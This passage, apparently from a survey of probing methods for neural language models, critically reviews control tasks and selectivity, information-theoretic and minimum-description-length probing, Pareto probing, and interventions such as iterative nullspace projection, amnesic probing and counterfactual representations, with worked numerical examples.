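Probes on layer 2 are only slightly more accurate than probes on the untrained network, but they are much more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 partly infer the part of speech from the word's identity, which is harder to recover from layer 2. If so, layer 1's slightly higher accuracy would not show that it represents parts of speech better.

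This is plausible, but layer 2 has higher selectivity only because the control task is harder there. Subtracting selectivity from part-of-speech accuracy gives a control accuracy of 71.2% on layer 1 and 65.2% on layer 2. So a layer can gain selectivity by losing information about word identity, without gaining any about parts of speech. The paper also says that layer 2's advantage is consistent across all probes and both tasks, but its bilinear probe for dependencies has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

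*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its method, which probes a model through prompts, reached 74.48% accuracy on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real tags. This small gap made the method look like the least selective in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a probe learns random labels without help from the representation. The objection seems right, because a probe has to identify a word before it can assign the label it learned for that word, and some representations make that easier than others.

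### Controls for other kinds of property

Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. The method works because words recur. A probe that has memorised a random label for "capital" can use it when "capital" appears in the test data. Test sentences are almost always new, so if each sentence had a random label, any probe would score at about chance on them, however much it could memorise.

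Recent work has adapted the method to another feature that recurs, the position of a hidden state. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states that two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, compute while writing out their reasoning. Its probes predict whether transplanting such a state leads to a successful answer. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore assigns a random label to each position, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

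*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. On parity, a task with two possible answers, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This control helps rule out errors in the set-up, but it doesn't test memorisation in Hewitt and Liang's sense. If the shuffled test labels have no connection with the shuffled training labels, even a probe that has memorised all its training data will do no better than chance.

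*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, takes high selectivity to mean that a representation genuinely encodes a property. But the untrained LSTM had a selectivity of 20.6 with a linear probe, so high selectivity does not show that a layer learned the property during training.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information $I(z;h) = H(z) - H(z \mid h)$. Nobody can compute the second term directly, because that would require the true probabilities $p$ of the labels given the vectors. A probe supplies its own probabilities $q$, and its average loss is

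$$H_q(z \mid h) = H(z \mid h) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. It follows that

$$I(z;h) \geq H(z) - H_q(z \mid h).$$

Every probe thus gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the property, and the probe with the smallest loss gives the closest estimate. If a larger probe performs better on new text, one should use it. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has merely learned the task, because a probe can learn the task from the vectors only if they carry the information.

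Pimentel and colleagues then show that this definition has an uncomfortable consequence. Computation cannot add information about a property, a result known as the data-processing inequality. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $s$ and nothing else, so

$$I(z; \text{BERT}(s)) \leq I(z; s).$$

The vectors also contain at least as much information as the sentence if BERT never produces the same vectors for two different sentences, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. This assumption is mild, since the space of vectors is so large that two sentences are extremely unlikely to have exactly the same ones. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and researchers could have known this without an experiment.

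An encrypted copy of a sentence would pass the same test, since anyone with the key could recover all the information. The proof therefore shows that saying a representation "encodes" a property means little unless we also limit how hard the information can be to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, writing that a perfect probe would teach us about language and not about the representation. They urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously but don't do so themselves.

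### Control functions

Instead of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues propose a control function $c$, which changes the representation and leaves the labels alone. Their main one replaces BERT's vector with a static vector for the same word. The gain is the extra information in the contextual vector:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(z;h) - I(z;c(h)) = H(z \mid c(h)) - H(z \mid h).$$

They estimated it for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using fastText, a widely used set of static vectors, for comparison. For each estimate they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the best. For four of the languages, the table shows how many bits of uncertainty about the label remain after the probe receives the vector. The gain is expressed as a percentage of the initial uncertainty.

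| Language | Part of speech: BERT | fastText | Gain | Dependency type: BERT | fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 4.4% | 0.45 | 1.00 | 12.2% |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.8% | 0.40 | 0.76 | 8.7% |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −3.5% | 1.17 | 1.23 | 1.6% |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −4.2% | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.2% |

An English part-of-speech tag starts with 3.61 bits of uncertainty. BERT reduces this to 0.23 bits and fastText to 0.39, so BERT's gain over fastText is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT had a positive gain on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, and its largest gain on dependency types was 12.2%, for English.

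The negative gains are impossible in theory, because the static vector is a function of the contextual one. They arise because even the best of 50 probes failed to extract information that BERT's vectors must contain. The experiment was meant to measure information, but it instead measured how easily a probe could learn from a limited training set, the quantity that Pimentel and colleagues had left undefined.

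Their objections to control tasks are stronger. A control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the label seen in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing the most selective probe therefore means choosing one that is bad at memorising, although knowing a language requires much memorisation. They also draw the opposite conclusion from Hewitt and Liang's error analysis. If a probe mislabels company names, they argue, the remedy is a more accurate probe, because it will make fewer misleading errors overall.

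### Do the two criteria agree?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that the dispute was smaller than it appeared. Rearranging the equations above gives the probe's loss as

$$H_q(z \mid h) = H(z) - I(z;h) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

A loss can be low because the representation contains much information or because the probe approximates the true probabilities well. Hewitt and Liang's distinction between the two is therefore valid. If one measures both kinds of control by loss instead of accuracy, both also have the form

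$$\text{loss}_{\text{control}} - \text{loss}_{\text{real}} = I(z;h) + (\text{KL}_{\text{control}} - \text{KL}_{\text{real}}) + \text{constant}.$$

With ideal randomisation, the two criteria differ only by terms that don't depend on the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the vectors, but Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because the word can be identified from the vector and the word determines the label. This dependence adds a term that is the same for every probe of a given representation, so it matters little when choosing between those probes.

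The experiments support the argument less well. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with over 10,000 settings on English, French and Spanish, and report that the criteria "highly agree with each other", but the rank correlations between selectivity and gain were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They defend these values by comparing them with the correlations between accuracy and loss for the same type of control, which they describe as a very strong baseline. But those correlations were also close to zero, between 0.06 and 0.18. The three comparisons in their table also omit the most direct test of the derivation, which would measure both controls by loss. Belinkov's review nevertheless describes the criteria as almost equivalent in both theory and practice. The theoretical claim is reasonable, but the correlations suggest that the choice between accuracy and loss could matter a great deal.

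### Measuring the effort with a code

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that can serve as a definition of ease of extraction, a month before Pimentel and colleagues called for one. Suppose Alice has a list of vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, an ideal code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for it. That is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits for 0.9, and 3.32 bits for 0.1.

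Bob can only decode the message if he has the same probe as Alice. In the online code, they avoid sending the probe by training it separately on labels that both of them already have:

1. They agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed, and divide the $n$ examples into blocks that end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$.
2. Alice sends the first block without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, this takes $\log_2 K$ bits per label.
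3. Both train a probe on the labels sent so far. Since the data and the seed are the same, they get identical probes.
4. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

If $p_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, adding up the costs gives

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(z_j \mid h_j).$$

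This invented example uses a dataset of 16 words, each a noun or a verb, and two models, A and B. For each block of words, the table shows the probability that the probe gives to the correct label for each word, and the total loss for the block.

| Words | Trained on | Probability, A | Bits, A | Probability, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 words | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
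| 5–8 | 4 words | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
| 9–16 | 8 words | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 2.58 |
| Total | | | 3.84 | | 9.52 |

Sending all 16 labels without a probe would take 16 bits. The vectors of model A reduce this to 3.84 bits and those of model B to 9.52. From the fifth word on, both probes always give the correct label more than half the probability, so both have 100% accuracy. The code for B is longer because its probe needed more examples and was less sure of its answers. Zhang and Bowman similarly found that the difference between trained and untrained networks appeared mainly when the probe had little data.

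In the other version, the variational code, Alice sends the probe as well as the labels. Its length is

$$L = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(z_i \mid h_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over the probe's weights $\theta$ that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe, and the second is the number needed to send the labels. Weights that need less precision take fewer bits. Training with this loss also removes unnecessary units, so the size of the remaining probe indicates how large a probe the task needs. On layer 1 of ELMo, two hidden layers that normally have 1,000 units each shrank to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task.

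### What the codes showed about ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers. The table shows online code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Real task, accuracy | Control task, accuracy | Real task, code | Control task, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

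At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, which would make the selectivity negative. The random labels still need a code 1.7 times as long, because the probe has to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes on this layer and found accuracy misleading for eight of them and code length misleading for none.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. Layer 1 had the higher accuracy with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%), but layer 2 did with another (97.48% to 97.38%). The code lengths for the two layers remained clearly different with every seed.

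They conclude that layer 1 is best for parts of speech, whereas selectivity favours layer 2. The two results are compatible because the measures treat word recognition differently. The code for the real tags is shorter whenever the representation helps a probe predict them, even by recognising the word, while selectivity is lower when a probe can easily recognise words from the representation. Dividing the control code length by the real code length also favours layer 2, by 6.2 to 5.4. Plain code length is probably the better measure for anyone who wants to know how easily a later system could learn part-of-speech tagging.

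Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the input had random weights. For parts of speech on layer 1, the trained model gave an accuracy of 97.8% and a code of 192,000 bits, while the random version gave 95.7% and 294,000 bits. They present this as a large difference that accuracy hides, but it is easier to see in the error rate, which nearly doubles from 2.2% to 4.3%. The reversal at layer 0 is better evidence for their method, because no rescaling of accuracy would correct it.

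Belinkov notes that a code length still depends on the type of probe, the training procedure and the dataset. The variational code also depends on $\alpha$, and *Pareto Probing* warns that a researcher could choose $\alpha$ to favour a particular kind of probe. Researchers still use MDL probing, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

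### Simple and accurate at once

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues no longer recommend simply taking the strongest probe. They argue that seeking accuracy alone turns probing into ordinary research on tagging, while preferring simplicity alone leads to absurd conclusions. For example, it would imply that one-hot vectors, which give every word its own dimension, encode more about grammar than BERT's representations do. The simplest probes do best on one-hot vectors because they can use little beyond a word's identity, which those vectors represent directly.

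Pimentel and colleagues propose training many probes and plotting the accuracy of each against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose three probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 and accuracies of 85%, 92% and 90%. The third is not Pareto optimal, because the second is simpler and more accurate. The other two form the frontier. The area under the frontier, known as the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes how well a representation does across the whole range of complexities, though Pimentel and colleagues advise showing the curve as well.

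There is no agreed definition of a probe's complexity. For linear probes, "Pareto Probing" used the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's size. To compare probes of any type, it shuffled the labels of the training examples and measured how many the probe could memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, it shuffled labels separately for each occurrence of a word and measured accuracy on the training data.

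Even with this more balanced method, static vectors did surprisingly well on parts of speech. With the nuclear norm as the measure of complexity, fastText and one-hot vectors beat multilingual BERT at every level in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the task. A dictionary gets 86% of English tags right, so context has little left to contribute.

They therefore tried full dependency parsing, using a parser with the component that reads context removed. The table gives the hypervolume, where higher is better.

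| Vectors | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one per word | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

BERT now clearly leads in Basque, English and Finnish, and by a smaller margin in Turkish. The results support the call for harder tasks, except in Marathi. They also show how easy the earlier tasks were, since English fastText vectors barely beat random ones here.

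This makes the disagreement over linear and multilayer probes seem smaller. A linear probe is a sensible default when the question is whether a property is easy to extract, and it needs less tuning to be selective. Because vectors can hold a property in a non-linear form, a multilayer probe is an easy check when a linear one fails. *Refit the Probe* runs this check in a test where its linear probe does badly, scoring 56.0% on one transformer layer. The multilayer probe scores only 52.5%, so the low score does not come from restricting the probe to linear functions.

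### How much data a probe needs

Marathi may be an exception because it has so little labelled text. In the 2020 study of control functions, the Marathi probes had 2,997 words for training and 412 for testing, compared with 203,762 and 24,958 in English. If two probes are about 90% accurate and make their errors independently, their scores on 412 words must differ by roughly 4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. On the English test set, half a point is enough. Many of the differences between layers and models in this literature are smaller than 4 points.

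Training a probe on too little data also understates what a representation contains, and training it on a large amount can hide the difference between a trained network and an untrained one. The online code deals with this by using training sets of many sizes. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to the full dataset. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) estimates how many more examples researchers need after a pilot study to tell two probing set-ups apart.

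If a probe relies on a pattern found only in its dataset, adding more data of the same kind does not help. Research in 2025 found that some probes learn such surface patterns and fail on new datasets.

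## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Selectivity and code length describe how well a probe can learn a property from a model's vectors. Neither measure involves the model's output, and the probe has no effect on that output. A probe's score alone therefore cannot show whether the model uses the property.

Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017), in *Investigating ‘Aspect’ in NMT and SMT*, compared what a probe could extract from a translation system with what the system wrote. The English sentence "He made dinner" can become "Hizo la comida" in Spanish if the event was completed, or "Hacía la comida" if it was in progress. The English verb has the same form in both cases, so any clue must come from its meaning or the rest of the sentence. The researchers labelled each English sentence with the tense in its French or Spanish reference translation and trained a logistic regression on the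 encoder's vectors. The probe was correct about 90% of the time, and the translations only 79%.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that decoding loses part of the information. That may be right, but the probe's task is easier, because it is trained only to choose between two tenses, while the decoder has to produce a whole sentence. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) similarly reports that even when a network predicted the wrong Basque suffix, its state largely encoded the information needed for the right one.

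Other comparisons gave mixed results. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easy to extract, as measured by code length. He also cites a 2020 study by Tamkin and colleagues, who randomised the weights of particular layers before fine-tuning. The layers that mattered for learning a task were not always those with the highest probe scores.

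### Training data in which a property cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether a model encodes a property that is useless for its task. They used natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They called this a control dataset and built two more, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

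They trained one set of models on each control dataset and another on a random sample of the same size from the ordinary data. Then they froze the models and trained probes on the sentence vectors, using the tense and number tasks of Conneau and colleagues. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent for an LSTM that averages its hidden states; guessing gives 50%.

| Property | GloVe vectors, ordinary data | GloVe vectors, property constant | Random vectors, ordinary data | Random vectors, property constant |
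|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference to the scores, but they fell by 10 to 20 points when the models started from random word vectors instead of GloVe. Someone who probed only the finished model could easily credit the inference task with information that came from GloVe.

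Even the models with random initial vectors scored above chance. Ravichander and colleagues say that memorised words cannot explain their results because no target word occurs in both the probe's training and test data. This does not rule out memorisation, at least for tense. Conneau and colleagues found that the other verbs in a sentence usually have the same tense as the main one, so a probe could memorise the vectors of common words such as "was" and "is". That would still support the main conclusion, because the probe would be reading tense from a model that did not need it.

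The control datasets are also imperfect, because an automatic procedure assigned their labels, which matched those of Conneau and colleagues only 88% to 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues therefore added an artificial task in which they controlled everything. Each example is a pair of strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, and the second string follows from the first if both begin with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings, and it had no connection with the answer. A probe could still predict from a string's vector whether it contained a *c*, with accuracy well above chance.

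Smaller networks encoded the *c* less well while doing the main task equally well. This suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information because nothing forces the network to discard it. On this evidence, a low probe score is better evidence than a high one about whether the model uses a property, provided that the probe is good enough, because later layers cannot take a property from a vector that lacks it.

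### Correcting a hidden state

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) changed the representations inside a two-layer LSTM language model and observed the effect on subject-verb agreement in its output. Their test sentences have at least three words between the subject and the verb, often including a noun of the opposite grammatical number, which can mislead the model. They counted the model as correct on a sentence if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

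They first trained probes to predict the verb's number from the network's state at each word. On the upper layer's hidden state, the probes were right 90% of the time when the model went on to choose the correct verb form and 62% of the time when it did not. This difference was already visible at the subject, before any misleading noun. Probes trained at the subject did badly on the states a few words later, because the network stored number in a different form there. A researcher with only one probe could have mistaken this change of form for a loss of information.

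The intervention works as follows:

1. Run the model up to and including the subject, then stop.
2. Let the trained probe $g$ predict the verb's number from the current state $h$, and compute its error against the correct number $z$.
3. Change the state slightly in the direction that reduces this error:

$$h' = h - \eta \, \nabla_h L(g(h), z), \qquad \eta = 0.5.$$

4. Continue with the rest of the sentence from $h'$, without changing any of the model's weights.

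For a logistic regression probe, the change is along the probe's own weights $w$. It equals $\eta (z - p) w$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $z$ is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and $p$ is the probe's probability of "plural". If the correct answer is singular, $p$ is 0.7 and $\eta$ is 0.5, the state moves by $-0.35w$.

Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions of them. There were only 41 original sentences, so the first gain amounts to three more correct answers, from 32 to 35. The 369 nonsense sentences provide better evidence, with correct answers rising from 261 to 279. Giulianelli and colleagues found little effect on the model's predictions of ordinary text. They concluded that probes can pick up features the model uses, and do not merely exploit chance patterns in a large vector.

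The method is a test of causation and would be of little use for improving a model in practice, because it requires the correct answer. It also shows only that the model responds when its representations are changed along the probe's direction. The model might have relied mainly on something else before the change.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Another approach is to remove a property and see what the model can no longer do. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues developed a removal method for a different purpose, to keep classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call it iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It repeats three steps:

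1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the part that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, and stop when it does no better than always giving the most common answer.

Suppose the property has two values and the probe's weights are $w$. The probe uses only a vector's component in the direction of $w$. The projection that removes it is

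$$h' = Ph, \qquad P = I - \frac{w w^{\top}}{w^{\top} w},$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. It follows that $w^{\top} h' = 0$ for every word. The vectors with a score of 0 form the nullspace of $w$, which gives the method its name. Among the projections onto the nullspace, this one moves the vectors least.

To illustrate one step in two dimensions, suppose the probe for grammatical number has weights $w = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and gives plurals positive scores.

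| Word | Vector | Score | Vector after projection | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.80, −0.60) | 0 |
| dog | (−1, −2) | −2.2 | (0.32, −0.24) | 0 |

For "dogs", the method subtracts $2.0 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.2,\ 1.6)$ from the vector. The first probe can no longer distinguish the two words, but they still lie at different points on a line. If plurals tend to lie further along it than singulars, a second probe can find the difference. A second projection would remove that line and leave every word at (0, 0), with no information. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so the method can run for many more rounds. A probe for a property with $k$ labels has $k$ lists of weights, and each round can remove up to $k$ directions.

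Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to GloVe vectors of words with male or female associations. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly beforehand and with 49.3% accuracy afterwards. A network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%. They had expected this, because INLP is only meant to stop linear classifiers from separating the groups. The result matters more when the aim is to find out what a model uses, because the model's later layers are not linear and may still use the information that remains.

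### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove six properties, one at a time, from BERT-base's last-layer vectors, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the first experiment, the input included every word, even the one BERT had to predict, and BERT was right 94% of the time.

Accuracy might drop because the vector is damaged in general, so they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

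| Property | Accuracy of ordinary probe | Directions removed | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of syntactic dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
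| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information hurt the model's performance far more than removing random directions did. Removing information about phrase boundaries did not hurt performance, although a probe could predict them with over 80% accuracy, compared with less than 60% for guessing. Elazar and colleagues found practically no rank correlation (0.085) between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of removing it. They concluded that a high probe score does not imply that the model uses the property.

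The phrase boundaries support that conclusion better than the correlation does. With only six properties, a correlation has to be very strong to stand out from chance. The damage also rises with the number of directions removed, without exception, from 22 for phrase ends to 738 for dependencies. Subtracting the damage done by random removal raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.58, which is still compatible with chance. The data therefore do not show that probe accuracy is unrelated to whether the model uses a property.

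The result for dependencies is also weak, because removing 738 directions left only 30, and removing random directions did almost as much harm. Elazar and colleagues then gave BERT the correct label of the removed property as an extra vector and trained the output layer again. This restored accuracy to about its original level or higher for both kinds of part-of-speech tag, but only to 73.8% for dependencies. INLP must therefore have removed other information along with the dependencies. Even a full recovery is not conclusive, because the extra training could repair some of the damage.

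BERT learned to predict hidden words, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each target word hidden. Accuracy was 57.0% before any removal. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered it to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it to 54.6%. Removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% and 56.2% respectively, compared with 57.5% and 57.3% for random removal. The effect is small, but it is enough that we can't describe phrase boundaries as "not used" in this setting. For dependencies, INLP removed 820 directions, more than the vectors have dimensions, so nothing was left to test, and random removal gave the same accuracy of 4.7%.

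BERT's mistakes are the clearest evidence that it uses parts of speech. Removing coarse tags lowered its accuracy on hidden determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6% and on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" for "and" and "say" for "of". Among about 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. General damage could make BERT worse at every kind of word, but it would not obviously lead BERT to predict so many nouns and verbs in place of function words.

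### Counterfactual representations

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) removed properties by training instead of projection. The method trained BERT further on its usual task while training a classifier to predict the unwanted property from BERT's vectors, and BERT to make that classifier fail. A second classifier could be added to protect a related property, with BERT trained to keep that property predictable. The resulting counterfactual model estimates what BERT would be like if it did not represent the unwanted property. Comparing its predictions with those of the original model gives an estimate of the property's effect.

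This method can remove nonlinear as well as linear information, and Belinkov reports that its estimates were accurate for models fine-tuned on later tasks. But Elazar and colleagues rejected such methods for their own experiments because training changes the whole model, and they wanted to know what the original BERT does. Elazar and Goldberg had also found earlier that a new classifier could often still recover a property after adversarial training seemed to have removed it.

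Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, changed the value of a property in a model's vectors without changing its weights. They used sentences with two possible structures, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. A model that uses syntax should change its prediction when its vectors are changed from one structure to the other.

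Tucker and colleagues produced the new vectors by starting from BERT's own and taking many small gradient steps to reduce the error of a syntactic probe, with one of the two trees as the correct answer. They stopped when the error had not improved for 5,000 steps. Giulianelli and colleagues had used the same idea, but with a single step and a yes-or-no property. Tucker and colleagues then put the new vectors back into BERT-large and ran the remaining layers.

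Using a three-layer version of Hewitt and Manning's distance probe to change the vectors toward the tree with the plural subject made words such as "were" more likely. The effect was statistically significant for changes at layers 6 to 14, among others. Changes made with the depth probe had no consistent effect, although that probe also scored well on ordinary sentences. Two probes can thus both extract syntax from the same vectors even when changes made with only one of them consistently affect the model's predictions.

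Tucker and colleagues ran the same test on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. They gave it sentences such as "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" and asked who was desperate. Probes found syntax in this model too, and the changed vectors produced the intended trees. But the model's answers depended more on which layer the researchers changed than on which tree they used. Tucker and colleagues thought this suggested that the fine-tuned model contained syntactic information it did not use, but acknowledged that they could not prove it.

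### Do the two conclusions conflict?

Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find features a model uses, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that they do not always do so. As stated here, these claims are compatible, though Belinkov presents them as contrary. Elazar and colleagues also found that BERT uses parts of speech. The disagreement is over how much a high probe score should count as evidence of use, and the experiments differ in ways that affect the answer.

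The most important difference is that Giulianelli and colleagues tested agreement, which depends on the grammatical number they changed, while Elazar and colleagues measured accuracy over all words. A property that matters for only a few words could look unused on the second measure, and this may have happened with phrase boundaries. Giulianelli and colleagues would likewise have found almost no effect if they had measured only the prediction of ordinary text, and they might have concluded that the model ignores number.

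After BERT's last layer, only the step that turns a vector into a word remains, and that step may not need phrase boundaries even if earlier layers do. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target words and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, phrase starts mattered most at layers 5 and 7, and phrase ends at layer 6. The finding that BERT does not use phrase boundaries therefore applies to the last layer when the words are visible.

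Adding the right information and removing it also test different things. An LSTM that stores grammatical number in several places would probably respond to a correction in one of them, but might be unaffected if researchers removed the information only there. Both results would be correct but incomplete accounts of how the model handles agreement.

### How far to trust an intervention

Elazar and colleagues say that removal should be complete and selective, meaning that it should eliminate all of a property without affecting anything else. (This is not the selectivity measured with control tasks.) They acknowledge that INLP only approximates both requirements, and that a model may not store a property separately from others.

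If removal is incomplete, a model may seem not to use a property it does use. The 85% accuracy on gender after INLP shows how much can remain. In BERT, later layers could also rebuild what INLP had removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on the later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Some of the information may have survived in non-linear form, and some may have come from the vectors of other words.

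If removal is not selective, a model may seem to use a property when it relies on something else that the projection destroyed. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. INLP did better on one standard measure of bias, but the paper argues that it is unlikely to remove subtler forms of bias, partly because most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. The later rounds were probably changing something other than gender.

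The single projection removes the direction between the averages of the two groups. With one word per group, as in the example above, the difference between "dogs" and "dog" is (3, 3). Removing that direction puts both words at (0.5, −0.5), so no classifier can tell them apart. With many words per group, only the averages coincide, but that is enough to prevent any linear probe trained with cross-entropy from doing better than one that ignores the vector. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, uses this fact to calculate the smallest change that removes all linear information, without training a probe. It avoids unnecessary rounds, but non-linear information can still remain.

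An intervention can also produce vectors unlike any the model processed in training. In the example, "dogs" scores 2.0 and "dog" scores −2.2, and projection moves both to 0. If no real word scores near 0, the model's errors may come from the unfamiliar vectors rather than the missing property. Removing random directions is a poor control for this, because words are unlikely to form two separate groups along a random direction. Setting a single neuron to zero raises the same problem. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adds that each projection shortens the vectors, so repeated projections eventually shrink them to zero.

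Its alternative uses a non-linear probe. If $s(h)$ is the probe's score for a two-valued property, with 0 meaning undecided, each vector moves by

$$h' = h - \frac{s(h)}{\lVert \nabla s(h) \rVert^2} \nabla s(h).$$

For a linear probe without a constant, this is the same as the nullspace projection. For a non-linear probe, the direction differs from vector to vector, so the method does not remove a whole dimension from all of them. It can also target information that INLP misses. However, the vectors still end up where the probe's prediction is uncertain, and there may again be no real words there.

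Tucker and colleagues reduced this risk by moving between two structures that the sentence allows. But thousands of gradient steps through a non-linear probe could still produce an unnatural vector, much as an adversarial image fools a classifier. They replied that an adversarial change makes a model wrong, whereas theirs moved both the probe and the model towards another valid reading. This is a good answer for the sentences with a missing verb, where the output changed as syntax predicts. It is a weaker answer for the question-answering model, where a lack of change might be due to the intervention rather than the model.

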